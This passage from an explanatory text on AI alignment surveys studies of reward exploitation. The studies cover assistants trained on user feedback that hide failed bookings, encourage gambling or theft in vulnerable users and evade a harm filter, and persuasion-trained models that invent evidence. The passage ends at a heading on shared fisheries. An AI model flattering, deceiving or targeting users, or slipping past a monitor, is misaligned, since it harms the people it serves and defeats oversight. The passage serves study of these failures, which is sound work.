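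Exploitation means getting higher ratings through tricks that work on real people. Two other kinds of fault differ from it. One is honest error, such as misreading a timetable and giving the wrong departure time. Such errors lower ratings about as often as they raise them, so training doesn't make them more common. The other is a trick that relies on a flaw found only in the simulator. If a simulated user gives 10 out of 10 to any reply containing the word "certainly", the learner will use the word constantly, but the trick will fail with real people.

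### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once somebody optimises for it. Suppose an assistant describes a laptop with four real strengths to a shopper who can't tell real strengths from invented ones. Each strength it mentions, real or invented, therefore adds 1 point to the rating she gives. A real strength also adds 1 point to her benefit, while an invented one takes away 2.

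| Strengths mentioned | Rating | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | −4 |

Up to the fourth strength, the rating measures the benefit perfectly, and a developer who compared the two then would see no reason to stop training. After that, the shopper loses 2 points of benefit for each extra point of rating. The RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how far the assistant goes, but it contains no information about where the real strengths end.

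### Training on thumbs-up

Companies have an incentive to train assistants on feedback from their users, because it is free and satisfied users come back. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this with four kinds of conversation:

- Therapy: the user describes a problem, such as gambling or an urge to steal, and wants encouragement to give in to it.
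- Booking: the user wants a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or ticket. The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- Advice: the user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as taking up smoking, and may then do it before rating the rest of the conversation.
- Politics: the user asks a question that reveals a political opinion.

A language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations. The learner was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Each round of training had four steps:

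1. A language model reads the conversation from the user's point of view and gives a probability for each rating from 1 to 10. The program averages the ratings, weighted by these probabilities, so a 60% chance of 8 and a 40% chance of 3 count as 6.
2. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
3. An algorithm called KTO makes the assistant's replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. Unlike DPO, it doesn't need pairs of answers to the same question.
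4. The updated assistant holds new conversations.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself supplied the ratings, except in the advice setting, where the researchers found it too unrealistic and used GPT-4o-mini.

The assistant began with almost no harmful behaviour outside the advice setting, but learned some in every setting within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained assistant called the plan clever and told her how to hide it. In the booking conversations, the assistant claimed that bookings had succeeded, carried on as if it hadn't tried to book, or talked the user out of the trip. In the advice setting, it left out the risks, and more of the simulated users took the harmful step. It also agreed with political views, however extreme. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became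 more harmful.

Some design choices encouraged this. The booking tool failed every time, unlike real ones, and in the advice setting the harmful action always led to a pleasant experience. Williams and colleagues accept that these features are unrealistic, and claim only that such behaviour can emerge, not that it would be this common.

### Finding the few who can be gamed

Most people with a gambling problem probably don't reward a therapist for telling them to keep gambling, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Some users were gameable, meaning that the assistant could win their approval with harmful replies. Their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the other users' profiles described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage those users' worst ideas while giving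 everyone else sensible advice.

An example shows why training finds such a small group. Suppose the 2% of users who are gameable rate encouragement 9 and sensible advice 5, while the others rate them 2 and 8. If the assistant treats everyone alike, its best option is sensible advice, with an average rating of 7.94. If it encourages the gameable users and gives everyone else sensible advice, the average rises to 8.02. A developer watching the average would hardly notice the increase, but training still favours the behaviour that produces it.

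The assistant can learn whom to target even when the profiles don't mention gullibility. In a follow-up experiment, the profiles differed only in the users' favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The assistant learned to target users who liked red, and learned faster than it had from the original profiles. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more careful. When the profiles and opening messages contained no clue, the assistant used the rest of the conversation to guess which users were gameable. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

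Standard tests missed most of this. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. Scores often barely changed even when every user in training was gameable. When only 2% were, the trained assistant scored the same as the original. The tests don't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

Reading the assistant's reasoning may not be a better check. When the researchers let a trained assistant think in private before it replied, it almost always used that reasoning to justify the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written.

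### Safety data and filters

Two common remedies worked less well than Williams and colleagues expected. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This reduced the harm only slightly, yet it improved the assistant's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, which could mislead a developer who relied on them.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. This often helped, though none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter's input showed the failed bookings, and its instructions gave hiding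 an error as an example of deception, yet it did not remove many of these conversations.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour, apparently from the borderline cases that remained.

### Competing for an audience

A seller or a political candidate has to win over an audience that could choose someone else. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to do this in three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches based on Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches based on biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts based on news articles. El and Zou prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

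The learners were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A learner wrote two messages based on each source, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different characters, chose between them and gave reasons in comments. One method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the learner on the message most characters preferred and the reasoning it wrote before that message. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the characters' comments.

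El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. They conclude that market pressure could start a race to the bottom, in which companies gain and the public is harmed.

The gains measure how often each trained model beat its untrained version, not sales or votes in the usual sense. The researchers compared the two on 1,024 new sources per task, so a gain of 7.5% means that the trained model won 57.5% of the comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. The first two pairs also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, for which deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The 4.9% gain is Llama's, while the 22.3% increase in disinformation is Qwen's. The table puts each increase next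 to the gain from the same run and adds a run in which disinformation fell.

| Task and run | Comparisons won | Harmful messages before | After | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
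| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

### What the percentages hide

GPT-4o detected the harmful messages by comparing each one with its source. For disinformation, it looked for numbers that the source didn't contain, such as 80 deaths in a post about a bombing when the figure in the article was at least 78. For sales, it looked for claims that would probably count as unfair or deceptive, such as calling a watch case silicone when the description didn't mention the material. People who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88.

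When harmful messages are rare, a few more of them produce a large relative increase. Qwen's 188.6% increase was a rise from about 17 to 49 posts with invented numbers out of 1,024. Llama's posts improved by 28.9%, but they still contained invented numbers more often than Qwen's did after the increase. Three extra misleading posts in every hundred could still do a lot of harm on a large platform.

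The increase in deceptive marketing, about three more pitches out of 1,024, may be due to chance. GPT-4o judged the messages three times, and its count of deceptive pitches from the untrained model varied between 18 and 26. The increase in invented numbers in Qwen's posts is far larger than this kind of variation.

The results also depended on the audience. The original characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiments with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Deceptive marketing and populist language rose again, by 18.0% and 19.3% on average. But disinformation in campaign speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell by 5.7%.

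### A prosecutor with fixed evidence

The effect was much larger in a more recent experiment, whose task makes invented claims easier to identify. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. The learner plays the prosecutor and has three turns to persuade a simulated juror. It may use only the listed evidence. Its reward is the increase in the juror's stated probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for keeping to the required format.

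For Qwen3-4B, the smaller of the two main models, the average increase with a stubborn juror who started at 10% grew from 0.49 to 0.86. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 steps of training. The trained models also invented more facts in two tasks they hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. These results support the main finding of the two earlier studies, though they don't exactly replicate either one.

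Wei and colleagues then examined whether the prosecutor knew that its claims were unsupported. In one murder trial, a rumour about a ghost had frightened the neighbourhood. The prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing, but the evidence didn't establish this. The researchers showed such claims to the model playing the prosecutor and asked whether they were true of the case. They would count a claim as deception if the model answered no, and as hallucination if it answered yes, because it hadn't recognised its own invention.

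As training went on, the models got worse at recognising a given set of invented claims, even though the claims they produced late in training were easier to recognise. They also made more mistakes when they had to answer mid-trial as the prosecutor.

The model may therefore have mistaken some of the inventions for facts. Such inventions still fit the definition of exploitation, because they became more common under a reward for persuasion and didn't help the juror reach a correct verdict. The inventions were among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger change in the juror's belief, as were some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument. The reward didn't depend on whether a tactic was legitimate.

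### Are simulated audiences too gullible?

These results might reflect how the simulated people behave more than how the learners do. A simulated shopper never receives the product, so it can't check the claims made about it. *CogManip* (2026), a test of how models manipulate simulated users, acknowledges that such users may lack real people's complex ways of resisting. El and Zou also note that real users know things that aren't in the prompt and could punish invented claims. The simulated customers who politely overlooked an agent's mistakes suggest that this concern is justified.

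Williams and colleagues reply that only a few real users need to resemble the simulated ones, since the assistant can learn to target such users even when they make up only 2% of the total. They expect such users to exist because some people want approval for what they already believe, some rate a reply before its bad effects appear, and some may deliberately reward harmful replies. Even sensible users can give a high rating to an assistant that hides a booking error from them.

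The reply is convincing for hidden errors, which affect everyone, but less so for the therapy conversations. With the ratings in the earlier example, encouragement raises the assistant's expected rating only if the assistant is more than 60% sure that a user is gameable. If half of all users are gameable, a clue that is 1.5 times as common among them as among others is enough, but if only 2% are, the clue has to be about 74 times as common. The profiles in the 2% experiment stated the relevant trait outright. Real clues may be much weaker, though an assistant that remembers months of conversations could combine many of them.

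Less gullible raters wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. Naous and colleagues report that their trained simulators criticise an assistant more realistically than prompted ones do, which should make them harder to please. But when Wei and colleagues made the juror harder to persuade, the prosecutor invented more. At the end of training, it used at least one invented claim in 73% of trials with a neutral juror and in nearly all trials with a stubborn one. A sceptical juror who can't check the evidence may just require stronger claims. Giving raters a way to check what they are told would probably help more.

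Evidence from real people is limited. In El and Zou's study, people shown pairs of sales pitches preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation. This suggests that the model's persuasiveness carries over to people, but it provides little evidence about its deceptions. There were only 49 pairs, so if 2.6% of the model's pitches were misleading, people would have seen only one or two of them. The participants also never saw the original product description, so they couldn't have detected an invented detail.

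Williams and colleagues did not test with real users, partly because doing so could have harmed them. They cite a 2024 study in which models learned through RLHF to convince human raters that wrong answers were right.

### Rating with hindsight

If people rate badly because they don't yet know the consequences, one remedy is to let them rate later, but waiting is slow and, for some kinds of advice, would be dangerous. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences instead. A simulated shopper talks to an assistant about three products and decides whether to buy one. The program then reveals whether the product meets her needs, and after that she compares the assistant's service with the service in another conversation. The assistant trains on these comparisons.

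The method works because the assistant can influence what the shopper expects but not what the program reveals. Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. An honest answer gets a rating of 3. A false claim that she believes gets a 5 if she never finds out and a 1 if she does. With immediate ratings, lying always gets the higher rating. With hindsight, she rates after seeing a simulated outcome. If that outcome wrongly shows an 8K picture 20% of the time, lying gets an average rating of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, still below the 3 for honesty. Liang and colleagues argue that the method can therefore tolerate an inaccurate simulation, even one produced by the assistant's own model.

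The measure of the shopper's true benefit runs from −1 to 1. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that doesn't meet her requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true benefit fell below zero, as in the laptop example. Both rose during training on ratings given with hindsight.

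The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, who had to find a product that met a stated requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is some of the best evidence that real people are gullible too. The participants rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

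Shopping suits the method unusually well because the program can look up whether a television has 8K resolution. The outcome of advice about a marriage or a career is much harder to simulate, and people may disagree about whether it was good. The simulation also has to run long enough for harm to appear. In the advice setting of Williams and colleagues, users who tried the harmful activity enjoyed it and rated the assistant more highly afterwards. An assistant that recommended cigarettes would be rewarded if the simulation covered only an hour, but probably not if it covered thirty years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need a more elaborate simulation.

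### Penalising the tactics

Developers can also try to reward persuasion while discouraging particular tactics. Wei and colleagues listed 11 forbidden ones, including false information, threats and pretending to have authority. The prosecutor used fewer of these tactics at the start when the prompt described them, or when it was first fine-tuned on arguments without them, but most of the benefit disappeared during reinforcement learning. In some cases the model's reasoning mentioned that a tactic was forbidden, but its argument used the tactic anyway.

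Teaching the prosecutor to recognise invented claims didn't help much either. It learned to recognise them almost perfectly, but it used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic in a trial worked better. With this penalty, an increase of 0.8 with two tactics received a reward of 0.2, less than an increase of 0.3 with none. The number of tactics per trial fell by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. The prosecutors still became more persuasive, but by only 27% and 26%, whereas the smaller model's persuasiveness had risen by about three quarters without the penalty. Starting from clean arguments written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, improved the results further. Tactics fell by 72% and 61%, and persuasiveness rose by 31% and 49%.

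Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, such as pressing the juror to change his mind, while distortions of the facts were harder to remove. The same language model also played the juror, identified which tactics to penalise and counted the ones that remained. The prosecutor could therefore have learned to use tactics that this model no longer detected, much as the booking assistant got around its filter. The researchers could check this by having people or an unrelated model read a sample of the final arguments.

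## Combining the values of people who disagree

Even a learner that never exploits its raters has a problem when they want different things. Some decisions affect everyone, such as the route of a town's only bus. The learner can't give each passenger the route she would choose, so it has to combine their preferences.

### One bus and three routes

Of the three routes in the earlier example, A scores 8 for speed and 2 for safety, B scores 5 and 6, and C scores 2 and 7. Sixty per cent of the passengers weight speed at 0.9 and safety at 0.1, and the other forty per cent do the reverse. A passenger's satisfaction with a route is the weighted sum of its two scores.

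| Route | Speed-minded (60%) | Safety-minded (40%) | Average | Worst-off group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7.4 | 2.6 | 5.48 | 2.6 |
| B | 5.1 | 5.9 | 5.42 | 5.1 |
| C | 2.5 | 6.5 | 4.10 | 2.5 |

A majority vote selects A. So does the utilitarian rule, which picks the option with the highest average (or total) satisfaction. The egalitarian rule selects B because it picks the option that is best for whoever is worst off.

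A developer who doesn't choose a rule for combining preferences still ends up using one. Suppose the passengers compare the routes in pairs and always choose the one they prefer. A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by 60 to 40. A reward model fitted to the pooled answers ranks A first and C last, even though C is the favourite of 40% of passengers. Pooling the answers is close to majority rule, with each passenger's vote weighted by the number of questions they answer. If each safety-minded passenger answers twice as many questions as each of the others, that group supplies 57% of the data and the ranking reverses.

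### Is one person's point worth as much as another's?

The utilitarian rule assumes that a point of satisfaction counts the same whoever receives it, which economists call interpersonal comparability of utility. The result can depend on this assumption. Moving the bus from A to B lowers each speed-minded passenger's satisfaction by 2.3 points and raises each safety-minded passenger's by 3.3. Weighted by group size, the loss is 1.38 and the gain is 1.32, so A wins narrowly. B would win if a point meant 5% more to the safety-minded passengers.

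The passengers' choices can't settle this, because they show how each person trades speed against safety but not how much she cares compared with someone else. A learner that assumes everyone is equally reliable may even mistake consistency for strong feeling. Choices depend only on η multiplied by the reward, as with the driver, so someone who chooses more consistently will seem to have larger rewards.

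Researchers therefore settle the matter by convention. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) assume that each person's satisfaction adds up to the same total over all the options. Each group of passengers has a total of 15, so the bus still takes A. Another convention, which also sounds fair, counts each person's best option as 1 and worst as 0. B is then worth 0.53 to the speed-minded and 0.85 to the safety-minded. Its average across all passengers is 0.66, compared with 0.60 for A, so the bus takes B.

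The egalitarian rule also requires comparing people, to identify who is worst off. Majority rule avoids this comparison, but it ignores how strongly people feel, so it would select A even if the majority barely cared and the minority were too frightened to board.

### Keeping several value systems

If the town ran two minibuses instead, each group could have its favourite route and average satisfaction would be 7.04. A learner that can treat people differently may therefore do better by not merging their values.

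Some of the researchers who inferred the values of simulated firefighters and Shanghai drivers have extended their method to societies whose members disagree. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that people nearly agree on what each value means in a given situation but weigh the values differently. Their algorithm learns one shared set of meanings, called a grounding, and several sets of weights, each for a group of similar agents.

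The agents compare pairs of journeys. They say which journey is better according to each single value, such as safety, and which one they prefer overall. After an initial fit to a fixed set of such answers, the algorithm cycles through four steps:

1. It assigns each agent to the group whose weights best reproduce that agent's overall preferences.
2. It adjusts the shared grounding and the groups' weights to fit the answers better.
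3. It trains a policy that can act on any set of weights, and uses the groups' weights to produce new journeys.
4. It asks a random selection of agents to compare some of these journeys, and adds their answers to the data.

The algorithm must also choose how many groups to keep, and it uses two measures to do so. Representativeness is the share of an agent's preferences that its group's weights predict correctly. Treating all the bus passengers as speed-minded would correctly predict 60% of their comparisons, and using two groups would correctly predict all of them. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. Including it makes the algorithm less likely to split the society into groups that want almost the same things.

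The researchers tested the algorithm ten times in each of two simulations. One is a smaller version of the burning building, with 400 states. In the other, a car has to reach its destination (achievement) while respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumpy roads (comfort). The baseline in the table also learns a reward for each value from comparisons, but it doesn't group the agents, so the researchers assigned them to evenly spaced sets of weights afterwards.

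| | Firefighters | Car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated agents | 15 | 28 |
| Different value systems among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Overall preferences predicted | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Overall preferences predicted by the rival | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| Judgements about single values predicted | 95–97% | 75–89% |
| Comparisons on which the closest groups disagree | 4.9% | 4.4% |

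Representing 14 value systems with about five groups led to a wrong prediction in roughly one comparison in eleven. That error rate may be acceptable for the sake of simplicity, but the average doesn't show whether the errors are spread evenly or fall mostly on a few agents whose weights resemble nobody else's. A group's weights are a compromise among its members, so this method can obscure minority values within a group, much as a language model obscures differences within the identity groups it plays.

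Asking about new journeys was important. A version that learned only from the fixed set of comparisons still predicted 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences, but the policies trained on its rewards were incompetent. Its reward function could rank the journeys in that set but failed once a policy began to search for journeys that would score well.

The simulated agents also had identical groundings, because the researchers built all of them around one set of true value rewards. The experiment therefore can't show how well the method works when people disagree about what a value means, as they often do about fairness. It also doesn't resolve the example of the town with one bus, because knowing that there are two groups doesn't determine which route the bus should take.

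### Why people might exaggerate

In an assistance game, a robot helps a person without knowing at first what she wants. The robot's reward is the same as hers, so she has good reason to show it her true preferences. Fickinger and colleagues study games in which a robot helps several people, called principals, and tries to maximise some combination of their rewards, such as the total. Each principal still cares about her own reward, so she may gain by misleading the robot.

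Suppose the bus company maximises average satisfaction, using weights it infers from how passengers behave. If the safety-minded act as if speed didn't matter to them, A's apparent average falls to 5.24 and B's rises to 5.46. The bus takes B, and the safety-minded get 5.9 points instead of 2.6. The speed-minded can respond by acting as if they cared only about speed, which puts A ahead again by 5.6 to 5.4. The bus then returns to A, and the company now has false records of what every passenger wants.

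Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a later paper with the same main title, show that it is easy to work out how much to exaggerate. They consider a robot that learns to match the average of the demonstrations it receives. For example, it might set an office thermostat to the average of the temperatures that two people choose when they are alone. If one person chooses 18°C, a colleague who wants 22°C can get it by choosing 26°C. When the demonstrations are routes on a grid, a computer can find the best misleading route very quickly, so the calculation isn't hard enough to stop people from misleading the robot.

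Changing how preferences are combined won't, in general, stop people from acting strategically. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if a rule never gives anyone a reason to act strategically, then either it allows at most two outcomes or one person decides. Rules that involve chance can meet this condition only by mixing rules of these two types.

Making people live with the results of their demonstrations can help keep them honest. The office worker might not want to sit at 26°C for a week to get 22°C afterwards. Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty is always people's best strategy if they care enough about the direct results of their demonstrations, compared with what the robot does later. Weaker concern for the direct results also helps. With three voters and three options, a voter can sometimes gain by misleading the others for a third of all possible preferences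 if voting has no direct consequences for her. That share falls to a ninth if her demonstration matters as much to her as the outcome.

Suppose a voter values the options at 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, and the other two voters have split between her second and third choices. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, and a random pick is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice instead, she gets 0.40, a gain of 0.07. But if she first has to live with whatever she votes for, she loses 0.15 by lying, so she does better by voting honestly.

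In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, who faced no penalty for exaggerating. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, partly by sending it messages far more extreme than ordinary conversation.

Even honest people may not give the robot enough information. If it sees only each passenger's favourite route, it learns that 60% want A and 40% want C, but not that B is a tolerable second choice for both groups. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot carry out a person's choice only if she hasn't made that choice before, so to get anything more she has to reveal her second choice, and later her third.

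The simulated agents in the study of value systems answered every question honestly because their designers programmed them to. Testing a rule for combining preferences on such agents makes the rule look safer than it would be with people who know how it works and can answer dishonestly to influence the result.

### A rule that people voted for

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) uses a learner to search for a way of sharing money that real people would vote for. Four players play a ten-round investment game. In each round, one player gets 10 coins and the other three each get the same number as one another, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a referee divides it among the players.

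The researchers started with three well-known ways to divide the fund. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of her 10 coins, and the three poorer players each put in both of their coins. The fund then contains 11 coins and grows to 17.6.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
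| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the share of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a drawback. Equal division rewards players who contribute nothing, and contributions under it fell over time. The libertarian rule encourages people to contribute but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in this example gets back half of what she put in, and rich players in the real game were reluctant to contribute when the others had much less.

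Koster and colleagues searched for a better rule in four steps:

1. They collected about 4,000 records of people playing the game, and trained neural networks to predict how many coins a person would contribute next.
2. They gave these simulated players a formula for voting. The more a rule had paid a player in relation to her starting coins, the more likely she was to vote for it. In trials, this had been the best predictor of people's votes.
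3. They used reinforcement learning to train a referee to win as many simulated votes as possible against a rival rule.
4. They tested the referee with new human players, added the results to the data, and repeated the process.

The trained referee mostly followed the liberal egalitarian rule but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

In the final tests, people played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. If three of the four voted for a rule, it had a 75% chance of being used in the last rounds. Each vote for a rule made it more likely to be used, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference. This is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because there were only two options.

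| Rival | Votes for the trained referee |
| --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Referee trained with rational players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared in the most unequal games, where the poorer players had only 2 or 4 coins each. In those games the trained referee got 47.4% of the votes, which is not reliably different from a tie. The human referees had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They tended to give the poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

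These votes were necessary because winning simulated elections shows only that the referee can please players who vote by the researchers' formula. The fourth rival in the table shows how a referee trained in simulation can fail with real people. Koster and colleagues trained it the same way, but its simulated players were not modelled on people and just learned to earn as much as possible. When starting coins were unequal, it paid mainly the three poorer players, who have most of the votes. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poorer players. When everyone started with equal coins, the two referees did about equally well, so realistic simulated people mattered most when the players' interests conflicted.

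The simulation also correctly predicted that the liberal egalitarian rule would be the hardest of the hand-designed rules to beat with people. It had been the strongest of them in a tournament among simulated voters.

Voting on how to share a few pounds is different from voting on values, because the players mainly rewarded rules that paid them well and may have different views about what is fair to strangers. Koster and colleagues also acknowledge that majority voting can favour the majority at the expense of the minority. Their game has one rich player and at least as many poorer ones, so a bias towards the majority looks like generosity to the disadvantaged. If three rich players could outvote one poor player, the same training might produce a rule that few people would call fair. The researchers suggest adding protections for minorities to the training objective, similar to those in many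 countries' laws.

### Training on repeated votes

Modelling voters from data is difficult because people behave differently under different rules. The designer needs good models of people to find a good rule, but also needs the good rule to collect the data for the models. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this field, describes a method called HCMD-zero that is meant to get around this problem. It starts with a referee that divides the money at random, so nobody has to guess in advance what a good rule would look like. People play two games under this referee and vote for the one they preferred, and the designers train simulated players on the results. They then train a new referee to win the votes of those simulated players, people play under the new referee, and the cycle repeats. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular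 than strong rules that people had designed.

The AI Economist, another project in the review, simulates workers who gather wood and stone, trade, build houses and pay taxes. Its designers gave the planner a fixed goal rather than having it learn from votes. The goal was to maximise productivity multiplied by equality, which is another rule for combining interests. The planner set tax rates above 50% for everyone and up to 80% for people on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that voters would accept these rates, and note that simulated workers may respond to taxes differently from real ones.

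None of these methods guarantees protection against strategic behavior. Participants who know that their votes will train a rule could vote to steer it, which resembles the exaggeration in assistance games but is spread over many rounds. Tacchetti and colleagues also describe training on votes as a limited form of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation and representative leadership. A vote records that a passenger opposes route A, but if she explained that one crossing near the school frightens her, the others might agree to move a stop. Tacchetti and colleagues hope that language models will help people reach agreements through discussion. If simulated people held the discussion, they could raise only the objections that the underlying model could generate.

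### Should preferences be the target?

The case for averaging is stronger than the bus example suggests. Averaging counts everyone, takes strength of feeling into account, and always gives an answer. Someone who didn't yet know which group she would belong to, and wanted the highest expected satisfaction, would choose A. The usual objection is that a person's later gain can make up for her own earlier loss, but the gains of passengers who want speed do nothing for those who are afraid on the bus every day. A defender of averaging can reply that the egalitarian rule is just as harsh in extreme cases, since it would make thousands of people much worse off to spare one person a slight loss.

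Keeping several value systems avoids this dispute for private matters, such as how an assistant phrases its advice. But even there, one user's request can harm other people, so somebody must decide which requests the assistant should refuse.

A third approach is to look for terms that everyone could accept. The passengers might agree that a shared route must score at least 4 for both speed and safety. Route A fails on safety and route C on speed, so the bus takes route B, and nobody has to compare one passenger's satisfaction with another's. People with opposite priorities can accept such terms for different reasons. But all three routes would pass with a minimum of 2, so the passengers may disagree about the minimum instead. People can also bluff in negotiations, and those who can more easily walk away usually get better terms. If the talks fail, the town will need a fallback, probably a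 vote.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue for agreed terms as part of a wider claim that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems, even when there is only one person to satisfy. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and the preferences change with the situation. A passenger may have no settled opinion about how many minutes a safer crossing is worth, because she doesn't measure time and safety on a common scale. A learner that fits a weight to her answers will then record a trade-off she never made. Pooling answers from many people makes the problem worse. For example, a reward model may treat raters' judgements of whether a reply is harmless as if they expressed what the raters want overall.

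Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A bus planner might have to put avoiding dangerous crossings ahead of keeping to the timetable, while a tutor or a general assistant would have other duties. Developers would not need to combine all human preferences into one objective for one powerful system. This fits how people already judge professionals. Passengers expect a bus driver to stop at red lights even if most of them are in a hurry; they don't expect the driver to satisfy their average preference.

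A critic can reply that negotiation brings preferences back in, since the terms people will accept depend partly on what they want. Roles are also least clear for new technology. Drivers have had a century of traffic law, but an assistant that gives medical, legal and romantic advice has no comparable tradition. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a broad review and a research agenda rather than a decisive argument, and researchers still have much to do to turn negotiated standards into training methods.

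If researchers want to estimate an average of bus passengers' preferences, accurate simulated passengers could in principle stand in for real ones. But if a standard gets its authority from people having agreed to it, simulated passengers can't replace real ones, because their agreement doesn't commit anyone who takes the bus. They could still help find proposals worth putting to real passengers. Koster and colleagues similarly recommend that AI help develop policies and that elected representatives decide whether to adopt them.

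## How individual agents' values affect the group

Agents that each pass an alignment test on their own can still produce a harmful outcome together, even if none of them intends it.

Suppose a lake holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. One fisher who takes 12 tons a month does no harm, because the remaining 88 tons grow back to 100. A test that gave each agent its own lake would therefore pass every agent that takes 12 tons. Now five such agents share one lake:

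| Month | Fish at the start | Caught | Remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

They catch 160 tons before the lake is empty. At 10 tons each, they could have caught 50 tons every month, or 600 in a year.

A better test would have asked each agent how much to take when four others are fishing. So the claim that individual tests miss group failures applies only when the tests leave out what the rest of the group does. Sometimes a tester can put that information into the question, but some failures depend on a long history of interactions that is hard to guess in advance.

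### Sharing a lake

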